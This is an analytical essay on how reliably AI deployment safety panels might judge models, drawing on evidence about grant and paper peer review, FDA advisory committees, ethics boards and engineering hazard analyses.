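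Agreement between reviewers is not especially high even in studies without range restriction. Erosheva and colleagues list three earlier studies that covered all submissions, in which the reliability of a single reviewer's score ranged from 0.14 to 0.41. Choosing reviewers differently may not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other were associated with agreement. Several were, but most of the effects were small.

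Measured agreement between deployment panels depends heavily on the choice of test cases. A developer could get an ICC above 0.6 by giving two panels a mixture of excellent and hopeless safety cases, and still know little about whether they would agree on its next model. If the developer's internal tests already screen out hopeless cases, the lower figure for close cases is more relevant.

### Three studies of whether discussion helps

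All the agreement figures above come from reviewers' scores before a panel met. Most funders, and presumably most deployment panels, then have the members talk. Discussion could affect how closely the members of a panel agree with each other, or how likely a second panel would be to reach the same verdict. An organisation that runs only one panel can observe only the agreement among its members, but agreement between panels matters more for deciding whether to trust the verdict.

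Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, studied committees that awarded research fellowships. Two members assessed each proposal in depth before the meeting and scored it on weighted criteria, using a detailed rating guide. At the meeting they presented their reviews and answered questions, and then every member gave an overall score. Discussion and rating by the whole committee made the process no fairer or more effective than using the two members' scores alone. But the two members had followed an unusually structured procedure, so discussion may have had less to correct than it would on a panel whose members arrive with loose impressions.

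In a stricter test, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels that judged the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland's health research council. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a literature review, gives the reliability in that study as about 0.23. Discussion did not improve reliability, so the Academy could have got equally reliable results from the reviewers' independent scores, without the cost of the meetings.

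The most detailed evidence comes from *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper in the same project as Pier's 2018 study. The team set up and filmed four mock NIH panels with 42 experienced reviewers. Three panels met in person and the fourth met by video. The panels drew on a common pool of 25 cancer research applications. Sixteen were versions that NIH had funded and nine were versions it had turned down, so the range of quality was somewhat wider than "funded applications" suggests.

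On each panel, three assigned reviewers closely read and scored each application. The panel discussed only the half with the best average scores. The assigned reviewers announced their scores and summarised their critiques, and after an open discussion they announced final scores. The other members then scored the application privately, and anyone who scored outside the range of the three final scores was expected to tell the panel.

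The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters:

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assigned reviewers, before the meeting | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Before the meeting, the panels' average scores agreed better than individual reviewers' scores did, by almost exactly the amount expected from averaging three independent scores. After discussion, the members of each panel mostly agreed with one another, but the panels agreed with each other no better than chance.

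The increase in agreement within panels is well established, since it appeared in all four. The decrease between panels is less certain. Final scores exist only for applications that a panel discussed, so range restriction may account for part of the fall in alpha. A separate comparison of the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed avoids this problem. The average gap between the highest and lowest panel's score grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on the nine-point scale, but with so few applications the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). It is safer to conclude that discussion failed to improve agreement between these panels than that it reliably increases disagreement between panels.

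Greater disagreement between panels also doesn't prove that discussion made their decisions worse. If one panel noticed a real flaw in discussion and the others missed it, the panels would disagree more even though that panel's verdict had improved. None of the three studies had an independent measure of which applications were best, so this remains possible. But if discussion mainly exposed flaws that any competent panel would recognise once somebody looked, we would expect panels to converge at least a little.

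Unlike studies that find low initial agreement, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that groups of usually three experts in the European Union's Marie Curie fellowship programme agreed closely both before and after they met to settle each proposal's score. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. When nearly every proposal is good, experts can give similar scores without being able to tell which is better. No second group judged the same proposals, so the figures do not show whether another three experts would have settled on the same score.

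Discussion often leaves the decision unchanged. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Discussion can matter more when new people join. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a funder that included patients and other non-scientists in its reviews. Only 13 of the 25 best proposals after the second phase had been among the best 25 after the first. The reviewers agreed more after talking, but each proposal had only one panel, so nobody could tell whether the new ranking was more repeatable than the old one.

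### How a panel can converge without becoming more reliable

One application in Pier's 2017 study, which the researchers call Molloy, shows how panels can diverge during discussion. Two panels gave it the same average score of 3.0 (lower is better) before their meetings. On one panel, the three assigned reviewers had each moved to a 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then said that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very favourable score. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two immediately did the same. That panel's final score was 50 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst), while the other panel's was 30.

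The chair may have been right about Molloy. But once one reviewer had given way, the other two reviewers' agreement was weak evidence that the concerns deserved a 5, because they might have followed a mistaken remark just as quickly. On OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the chair also makes any final decision the group needs, so a similar remark there would carry even more weight.

When panel members conform to the assigned reviewers' scores, they agree more with each other whether or not the shared verdict is correct. NIH's procedure encourages this by asking members to say so when they score outside the assigned reviewers' range. Erosheva and colleagues cite evidence that members follow the assigned reviewers' scores very closely. A panel of 12 may therefore provide little more independent judgment than the three people who read the application.

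The order of speaking also matters, because whoever speaks first gives the others a starting point, and they may adjust their views towards it without noticing. This can make the panel's verdict less reliable. Suppose the variance in merit between applications is 1, and each panel member's independent error has a variance of 3. If three members submit sealed scores and the panel averages them, the error variance falls to 1, and the verdicts of two such panels correlate at 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If all three members instead adopt the first speaker's score, they agree perfectly, but their verdict contains all of that speaker's error. The correlation between two such panels is then 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, the same as if each panel had only one member.

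Real panels fall between these extremes. When members give each other's views equal weight, discussion reproduces the average they could have calculated without meeting, which is consistent with the Finnish result. Discussion improves on that average only if it corrects errors, for instance when a member points out a fact the others had overlooked.

Often the member who knows such a fact doesn't mention it. People tend to discuss what several of them already know, because more of them can bring it up and the others can confirm it. Suppose all the evaluators on a deployment panel have read that monitors caught 98% of planted attacks, but only one knows that the test left out attacks in languages other than English. If that evaluator stays quiet, assuming the point is minor or already known, the discussion will make the panel more confident in the 98%. On a second panel, the informed member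 may speak up and change the verdict, so the two panels would reach different verdicts even though the members of each agreed. None of the three grant studies planted a fact with one member to see whether it came out, so we can't tell from them how much this contributes to disagreement between panels.

The project's filmed meetings provide some evidence that conformity plays a part. Pier and colleagues counted 71 occasions on which members justified their own scores or challenged someone else's, taking about 31 minutes in total. In their slides *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report a correlation of 0.98 between the number of these exchanges and how far reviewers' scores converged. The correlation appears to compare only four panels, and members who start far apart may simply have more reason to talk about scores. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. NIH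 labels its scores with words such as "excellent" and "outstanding" without defining the difference, so each panel works out its own meaning. "Sufficiently minimize", the standard in OpenAI's framework, leaves each panel at least as much room for its own interpretation.

UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* quotes a question Pier drew from the project, "Would it be better for the reviewers not to meet?" The evidence gives some support to not meeting for routine grant scoring. The case is weaker for a deployment panel, where one overlooked fact can matter more than all the scores. A panel can meet to give such facts a chance to come up, and still limit conformity, if each evaluator submits a written verdict with reasons before anyone speaks. It can then start the discussion with findings that only one member reported. If the panel keeps the original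 verdicts on record, whoever makes the final decision can see whether five evaluators reached the same conclusion independently or one persuaded the other four.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a way of preparing people for such discussions. They randomly assigned 1,173 members of the American public to spend seven minutes talking to an AI chatbot, writing down their thoughts, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot asked its users what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, without recommending a position. Participants then discussed a disputed policy in groups of three. The groups that had used the chatbot gave better reasons and treated counterarguments with more respect. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on overall discussion quality than groups in either other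 condition, and the benefit was mainly in groups whose members disagreed.

This sizeable randomised experiment measured how well people argued, not whether they reached correct or repeatable conclusions. The AI model that guided the participants also graded their discussions, so it may have favoured habits of argument it had encouraged, although the researchers checked the grades against another model and a sample of human judgments. Participants who used the chatbot tended to change their minds before the group met, while the others tended to do so during the discussion. This is encouraging for deployment panels because evaluators who settle their views beforehand may be less inclined to follow the first speaker, though preparing with the same chatbot could give them a shared bias.

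## How many faults a reviewer finds

For safety, the faults that evaluators notice matter more than how closely their scores agree. Two deployment panels can give similar scores and both approve a dangerous model because nobody noticed, for example, that its monitoring doesn't cover one of the ways customers can access it.

### One reviewer's share of the issues

Liu and colleagues measured what individual reviewers notice, using the public reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. They had 2,319 reviews of 298 papers, and each paper had six to eleven reviewers across its two committees. They used a language model, Grok 4.5, to split the reviews into single comments and match those that made the same point. Two comments counted as one issue even if one was more specific, as when one reviewer complained that the authors tested only one task and another asked them to add a particular second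 task.

On average, a paper's reviewers raised 27 distinct issues between them, about five each:

| | Share of issues that anyone raised | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 20% | 6% |
| One committee (three or four reviewers) | 57% | 18% |
| All of a paper's reviewers | 100% | 31% |

Most of these issues (81%) were each raised by only one reviewer. Five issues per reviewer is a plausible count, since *PRAIB* (2026) reports an average of 5.6 weaknesses per review (median 4) in 804 human reviews from 2025. The two counts aren't quite comparable because Liu's analysis also included praise.

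### Estimating the issues that nobody raised

The last column of the table includes issues that no reviewer raised, so Liu and colleagues had to estimate it. They used Chao2, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area when surveys have missed some. If reviewers keep raising the same issues, there are probably few left to find, but if hardly any issue is raised by more than one reviewer, the next reviewer will probably raise new ones.

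Suppose m reviewers raise S distinct issues, of which f₁ come from exactly one reviewer and f₂ from exactly two. Then:

estimated total = S + ((m − 1) / m) × f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

Suppose four evaluators read a safety case and raise 12 issues. Nine come from one evaluator each, two from two evaluators and one from three. The estimated number of unseen issues is 3/4 × (9 × 8) / (2 × 3) = 9, so the panel found 12 of about 21. If another panel of four also raises 12 issues, but three come from one evaluator each, eight from two and one from three, the estimate is 3/4 × (3 × 2) / (2 × 9) = 0.25. This second panel has probably found nearly everything that evaluators like its members would find.

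The formula comes from a simple model. Suppose there are N issues, and each reviewer independently has the same chance p of raising any one of them. The expected numbers of issues raised by nobody, by exactly one reviewer and by exactly two are:

- f₀ = N(1 − p)ᵐ
- f₁ = N × m × p(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹
- f₂ = N × m(m − 1)/2 × p²(1 − p)ᵐ⁻²

Dividing f₁² by 2f₂ cancels p² and leaves f₀ × m / (m − 1), so we can calculate f₀ from f₁ and f₂ without knowing N or p. The small corrections in the version above improve the estimate when counts are low and avoid division by zero. The formula tends to underestimate the total because some issues are always harder to notice than others.

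The Chao2 estimate of the total was about 90 issues for the median paper. But the estimate is very sensitive to whether the judge recognises two comments as the same issue. In the first example, suppose two of the nine issues from single evaluators were the same point in different words. The panel would then have raised 11 issues, seven by only one evaluator each and three by two, and the estimated total would fall from 21 to about 15. Any match that Grok missed would have inflated the NeurIPS estimate too, so the 6% is much less certain than the 20%.

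The public reviews cover only accepted papers, which may also have reduced the overlap. Since one committee's recommendation was usually enough for acceptance, the experiment's counts imply that the committees had split on about two-thirds of these 298 papers. Reviewers may have raised more issues in common on papers where the committees agreed.

The 6% figure is also not the chance that an expert notices a serious hazard, because it counts a missing citation as much as a broken proof, and reviewers may notice small problems without writing them down. The estimated total leaves out anything that no reviewer from this pool would raise. If every evaluator on a deployment panel has the same background, the estimate will omit any hazard that people with that background overlook, however many of them the developer consults.

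Developers can apply similar reasoning to their own tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for bounding the chance that a system's next output contains a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. The developer can check the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. However, the bound doesn't account for severity. A one-in-10,000 chance of a new failure may be acceptable if the failure deletes a file, but not if it helps someone build a weapon. The guarantee also requires the developer to know how the test tasks differ from real use, which is difficult when some users will look for ways to cause harm.

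### Wrong criticisms and neglected ones

A reviewer can also report a fault that isn't there. Liu and colleagues used Grok to check criticisms of 101 of the papers against the text. To classify a criticism as refuted, Grok had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper as evidence. Of the criticisms that the paper itself could settle, Grok classified 18% as refuted and 34% as correct, and it could not clearly decide the rest. It was right on 48 of 50 test items with known answers, but these tested only whether it could detect that a paper omitted something.

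The 18% is probably too high. Grok read the final versions of the papers, which the authors could revise after seeing the reviews, and 89% of all the refuted criticisms, concrete or not, were based on the assumption that something was missing. Some of those criticisms may have been correct until the authors acted on them. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used labels based on experts' judgments and found factual errors in only 4.8% of review comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of those on natural-science papers. The comparison is loose because these figures include comments by AI reviewers and cover a wider range of comments.

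Criticisms that both committees made were no more likely to be correct than criticisms that only one made. If that is right, a deployment panel shouldn't treat a second evaluator's agreement as a substitute for checking the claim. But the authors' revisions could explain this result too. When both committees ask for a missing experiment, authors have more reason to add it, and Grok would then wrongly mark both requests as refuted.

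The number of reviewers who raised an issue did affect whether area chairs mentioned it in their decision notes. The notes mentioned 6% of the issues raised by one reviewer on the committee, 27% of those raised by two, and 57% of those raised by three or more. Whether the criticism was correct made no difference. A note contained about four claims on average, while the reviewers had raised 18 issues, so chairs may have left out many issues because they were minor. Still, a panel chair who summarises the points that several people made will tend to leave out a hazard that only one evaluator noticed.

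### Errors that researchers planted

Researchers can avoid having to decide which criticisms are right by planting errors in a paper. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper accepted by the BMJ, a general medical journal, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed the number found.

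A larger BMJ experiment tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After they had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received materials to study at home, and a control group got neither. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that:

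| | No training | Home study | Training day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. By the third, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Those figures come from a single trial and match the results for the BMJ's third paper, so they aren't independent confirmation.

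Selecting better reviewers may help more than a day of training. In another experiment with a fictitious manuscript, Michael Callaham and colleagues found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those they rated poorly. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance poorly predicted how well they found flaws, so a developer can't identify a good evaluator by strictness alone.

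The BMJ reviewers' verdicts were much better than their lists of errors. Even without training, 76% correctly recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found only about two of its nine major errors. Any one of several errors could have persuaded them, whereas a safety case may have only one serious flaw. On the first BMJ paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, so if the flaw were as hard to notice as a typical one of those, a single evaluator would find it about 29% of the time. Adding evaluators would help, but less if they often overlook the same things.

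Some reviewers may have noticed more faults than they wrote down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who unknowingly took part in one of the BMJ's experiments, wrote to Times Higher Education that she had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. Schroter's team acknowledged that reviewers might stop once they had enough to condemn a paper.

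Early stopping can't explain all the missed errors, though. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) separated reviewers who recommended rejection from those who didn't. The second group had no such reason to stop, yet found fewer errors. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning the trial had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. At least some reviewers therefore missed a major error and gave the wrong verdict.

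Time is a better reason to expect deployment panels to find more faults. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of under two hours on each paper. An evaluator with two weeks should find more, although a safety case may also be longer and its developer may have worked hard to make it persuasive.

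### Shared checklists

Training is supposed to help each reviewer notice more faults, whereas a checklist makes all the reviewers consider the same questions. Liu and colleagues built a checklist from past reviews by keeping the criticisms that a reader could settle from the paper's text, grouping similar ones and turning each group into a question. A few broad questions, such as whether a paper makes adequate comparisons with earlier methods, would apply to almost every paper, while thousands of narrow questions would each rarely apply to more than one paper.

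To choose between these extremes, the researchers looked for the level of detail at which reviews of the same paper overlapped most compared with reviews of different papers. For NeurIPS this was 100 questions. At that level, about 16% of a reviewer's checkable claims fell under a question that another reviewer of the same paper also raised, compared with 6% for a reviewer of a different paper.

A shared list reduces noise because reviewers no longer differ so much in what they look at. But it can also move all their scores in the same direction, by drawing attention to what is on the list and away from everything else. For a committee that averages its members' scores:

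expected squared error = (variance of one reviewer's score / number of reviewers) + bias²

Since extra reviewers reduce only the first term, a checklist helps small committees most and can make large ones less accurate.

Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated AI reviewers on 30 papers from NeurIPS and 30 from ICLR. They defined the correct score for each paper as the average from nearly 50 simulated reviewers without the checklist, so unaided reviewers had no bias by definition. The first row below gives their results for one reviewer, and the other rows follow from the formula:

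| Reviewers | NeurIPS, no checklist | NeurIPS, checklist | ICLR, no checklist | ICLR, checklist |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

With three reviewers, the checklist reduced the squared error by 58% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR compared with unaided committees. This advantage disappeared at about ten reviewers for NeurIPS and five for ICLR, where the checklist introduced more bias.

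Much of the drop in noise came from the simulation's design, because the researchers told each unaided AI reviewer to concentrate on a different group of issues but gave the other reviewers the same checklist. The unaided scores did vary about as much as those of human reviewers on one NeurIPS committee (a variance of 0.84 against 0.93), but less than the human scores pooled from both committees (1.50).

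The definition of error is a bigger problem for safety. If a checklist helped every reviewer notice a real flaw that most unaided reviewers miss, their scores would move away from the unaided average, and the simulation would count this as bias. The 58% therefore means that a small committee's score came closer to a large committee's, which is only weak evidence of whether the small committee found more serious faults.

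Liu and colleagues also had 20 people each rank two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one set with the checklist already filled in by an AI model and one without it. Participants put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the checklist, barely better than guessing, and 22% with it. However, the study used only six papers and treated the order of their NeurIPS scores as correct. The checklist came from NeurIPS reviews, so participants may have done better partly because they learned from it what NeurIPS reviewers like.

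Trials of checklists at journals have had mixed results. Cochrane's review found that emailing reviewers a reminder to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a randomised trial in which suggesting checklists to reviewers had no significant effect, but adding a methods expert improved the papers. The researchers did not know whether the reviewers had used the checklists. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior reviewers trained to use an online checklist tool spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process.

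One plausible explanation is that reviewers often ignore a checklist that arrives with the paper, but benefit when they have to work through it or someone has filled it in. *FactReview* (2026) found a similar benefit from giving reviewers a finished AI report. Ten graduate students found 9.4 known issues per paper in 25 minutes with the report, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes in the slowest condition. But everyone who relies on the same report inherits its omissions, and in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) every AI system tested missed the same seven of 100 planted errors.

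For a deployment panel, a checklist based on past safety cases could stop evaluators from forgetting a known weakness, such as monitoring that nobody has tested in other languages. It would not list a hazard that first appears with the next model, and evaluators answering a hundred questions may be less likely to look for one. A panel could reduce this risk by having each evaluator search for faults and record them before opening the checklist, although none of these trials tested that order.

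## Safety panels in medicine, research ethics and engineering

Almost all the evidence so far comes from papers and grant applications. The argument for applying it to deployment panels runs as follows:

1. Equally qualified reviewers, and committees of reviewers, often disagree about the same work.
2. They disagree because they judge complex evidence against a loosely worded standard, and because each of them notices only some of its faults.
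3. Deployment panels judge complex evidence in much the same way.
4. Two equally qualified deployment panels would therefore often disagree about the same model.

There is strong evidence that reviewers disagree, at least about work near the threshold. The explanation is plausible, although few studies separated the possible causes. Most objections are to the claim that deployment panels resemble review committees.

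### Objections to the comparison

Conferences rank papers for a limited number of places, so the acceptance threshold usually falls among many papers of similar quality. A deployment panel has no quota and judges one model against an absolute standard. If most models are clearly safe enough or clearly too dangerous, two panels could be as noisy as NeurIPS committees and still rarely disagree.

Suppose the errors in each panel's rating of a model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the model deserves a rating two points above the threshold, each panel has a 2.3% chance of refusing it, and two panels will split about 4% of the time. If it deserves a rating only half a point above, they will split 43% of the time. The objection therefore depends on how many models are close calls. There may be many, because safeguards cost money and a developer has little reason to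 add more once it expects to pass.

Evaluators may also have far more time than the BMJ's reviewers did. The extra time should reduce disagreements caused by careless reading, but it does less to resolve disagreements about how to judge a finding, such as whether catching 98% of planted attacks is good enough.

Experts on a safety panel can disagree even when the question is factual. Peer reviewers judge novelty and interest, which are partly matters of taste, whereas whether a model would help a novice make a weapon is a matter of fact. But nobody can observe the answer when the panel meets, so evaluators have to infer it from a limited set of tests, and experts disagree about inferences too. The evaluators then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which isn't a factual question.

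The best reason to expect more agreement from deployment panels than from peer reviewers is that the panels can ask for new tests. If two evaluators disagree about whether a monitor catches attacks in other languages, the developer can test it, whereas a conference whose reviewers disagree about whether a method would work on other data usually has to decide without knowing. New tests help only with disputes that a test can settle, and only when someone on the panel has thought of the problem.

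Other differences make the evaluators' task harder. A developer chooses which tests to run and report, and may earn a great deal from approval. Authors also want their papers accepted, but they rarely have as much money at stake or as many staff to make their case. These differences may not make panels disagree more, since two panels that read the same selective evidence may well make the same mistake.

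Evaluators also get little feedback, because severe harms are rare. If a panel approved 100 models that each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 37% chance that none of them would cause one.

These arguments support different conclusions, and nobody can tell by reasoning alone how much each one matters. But other panels already judge safety under some of the same conditions, and researchers have studied how well they agree.

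### Drug advisory committees in the United States

Before approving a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can consult a committee of outside experts and a few patient and consumer representatives. The committee typically meets in public for a day, discusses evidence largely from the manufacturer, and votes. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. These committees have some of the advantages that critics of the comparison with peer review point to. They judge one drug at a time without a quota, and the main evidence is usually a clinical trial that measured what happened to patients.

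Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, the committee voted on whether to approve a new drug. It was in favour 149 times and against 66 times, and four votes were tied. The FDA's decisions compare with these votes as follows (the later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced):

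| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 | 142 |
| Committee in favour, FDA did not approve | 22 | 5 |
| Committee against, FDA approved | 8 | 20 |
| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 | 40 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.68 |

A kappa of almost 0.7 is twice the figure for NeurIPS, but it doesn't measure agreement between two independent panels. The FDA organises the committee, writes its questions and knows how it voted before making a decision. Daval and colleagues point out that the high agreement could mean that the experts persuade the FDA, that they correctly guess what it was going to do, or that it arranges committees that favour the decision it wants.

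Other counts show more disagreement. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and less often when the members were united, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. When the two disagreed, the FDA was usually more cautious. The table appears to show the reverse by November 2022, mainly because the FDA kept approving drugs for years after the vote, sometimes with new evidence and usually without asking the committee again. A third of the drugs that a committee had voted against were eventually approved, so many of these refusals only delayed approval.

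In eight cases a committee voted twice on the same drug. Six votes changed from against to in favour, and none changed the other way. New evidence may explain all six changes, so they can't be used to measure noise in the committees' judgments. They show that a manufacturer can gain from returning to the committee, and a developer whose model has been refused might reasonably expect to gain from a second review too.

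The FDA can also avoid a committee's advice by not asking for it. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Even a reliable deployment panel offers little protection if the developer decides which models it reviews.

### How often committee members disagree

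How often the members agree with one another depends on how they vote. Until 2007 they voted aloud, one after another, and each gave reasons. They then switched to voting simultaneously and explaining their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices between 1999 and 2016, found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the switch.

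Part of the earlier unanimity may have come from members following those who voted before them. But the transcripts suggest that discussion changed too, with members asking each other more questions, sharing the speaking time more equally and covering a wider range of topics. The wider range accounted for most of the fall in unanimity. The FDA later withdrew, or gave its most serious warning to, a smaller proportion of the drugs that committees had recommended. This is rare evidence that a committee's procedure affects how often it makes false approvals, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the FDA may have contributed.

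Large committees are seldom unanimous, so a unanimity rate of 26% can coexist with secure majorities. If 15 members each had an independent 90% chance of voting the same way, all 15 would do so only 21% of the time, but the majority would almost never change.

A better test is whether two groups of members would produce the same majority. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* allows a rough answer. At 88 meetings, about half the members were permanent and half were temporary. The temporary members' recommendation matched the FDA's later action in 77 cases, and the permanent members' in 71. The two groups must therefore have made different recommendations at between 6 and 28 of the meetings (7% to 32%). Both groups heard the same discussion, so two separate committees might differ more often.

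Members of the FDA's cancer drug committee rarely say that they find their votes difficult. For *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read the explanations that members gave for their votes between 2008 and 2022. Members voted for the manufacturer 489 times and against it 490 times, yet only 9.3% of the explanations mentioned difficulty or reluctance. The researchers take this as a sign that yes-or-no votes usually capture what members think. It may also mean that members who disagree are each confident, as many NeurIPS area chairs were when they stood by their own committee's decision. Members may also have been reluctant to admit doubt in public.

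### Ethics boards that reviewed the same study

Ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, decide whether research on people may go ahead. When a study takes place at several hospitals, each hospital's board may have to review it, so researchers sometimes get many verdicts on one study without setting up an experiment.

In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) describe how 14 boards handled the same study of ways to improve health care. All but one of the boards reviewed it independently. Twelve used a faster procedure and two discussed it at a full board meeting. Eleven of the 14 required documented consent from participants. Two of these boards picked at random would have differed over the procedure 26% of the time and over consent 36% of the time.

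One study isn't enough to calculate kappa or to tell whether the boards would have agreed about a dangerous proposal. The boards disagreed about which protections participants needed, not about whether the research was worth doing. A deployment panel faces a similar question when it decides which safeguards a model needs. However, the evidence is limited and more than a decade old.

One possible cause is that boards have little to guide them beyond general principles. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports a complaint among researchers that nobody compiles boards' past rulings, so each new board invents many of its own rules. Deployment panels will have the same problem if developers keep their panels' reasons private.

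Multiple reviews are also slow. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that lost an estimated six to eight months to them. The US National Institutes of Health now advises trials at several sites to use a single board, according to *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine*. This saves time and prevents contradictory verdicts, but it doesn't make the boards more reliable. The result still depends on which board reviews the study, and nobody sees what the others would have decided. If applicants can influence the choice, they can look for a lenient board.

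### Hazard analyses repeated by separate teams

Engineers have come closer to running the two-panel experiment on safety assessments. In failure mode and effects analysis, which is common in the aerospace and car industries, a team maps a process and lists the ways each step could go wrong. It scores how severe, how likely and how hard to detect each failure would be, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

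In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two teams from separate hospitals in one English health service trust. Each team analysed how staff use two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into the same main steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have set different priorities.

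The formula that Liu and colleagues applied to reviewers' comments gives an estimated total of about 143 failures, of which the two teams together found 83 (58%). The hospitals' incident reports provide a rough check on this. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed. The close match is partly luck, because seven of the other nine incidents were omitted doses, the problem that staff reported most often. Comparing the teams' lists could not have revealed this problem, because both teams had overlooked it.

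Multiplying the scores can also exaggerate small disagreements. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 8 for detection gets 192, and so does one that scores 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point for severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216.

Shebl's exercise involved only two teams, and hospitals still discard data that would add to it. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored failures independently, but the team didn't formally record the discrepancies between their scores and discussed them until it agreed.

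In the most thorough test, seven experienced European teams each assessed the risks of a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The teams received the same documents, could visit the site and shared the answers to their questions. Six estimated how often particular accidents would happen. Estimates of how often the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks would break or come loose ranged from once in 270 years to once in 6.7 million years. Estimates for a rupture of the main refrigerated tank differed by a factor of 100.

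Some of the gap came from teams interpreting the question differently. When they estimated how often a certain pipe would break, for example, one team considered 10 metres of it and others 800 metres or more. Teams also took failure rates from different databases and meant different things by "catastrophic event" and "likely event". The differences were large enough to change decisions about what people could build near the plant.

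Yet every team identified the most important hazards, and the six that estimated frequencies mostly agreed about which accidents were most and least likely. This weakens the objection about absolute standards, because these experts were much better at ranking hazards than at estimating how likely each one was. A deployment panel has to decide whether a model's risk is low enough, rather than whether it is lower than another model's.

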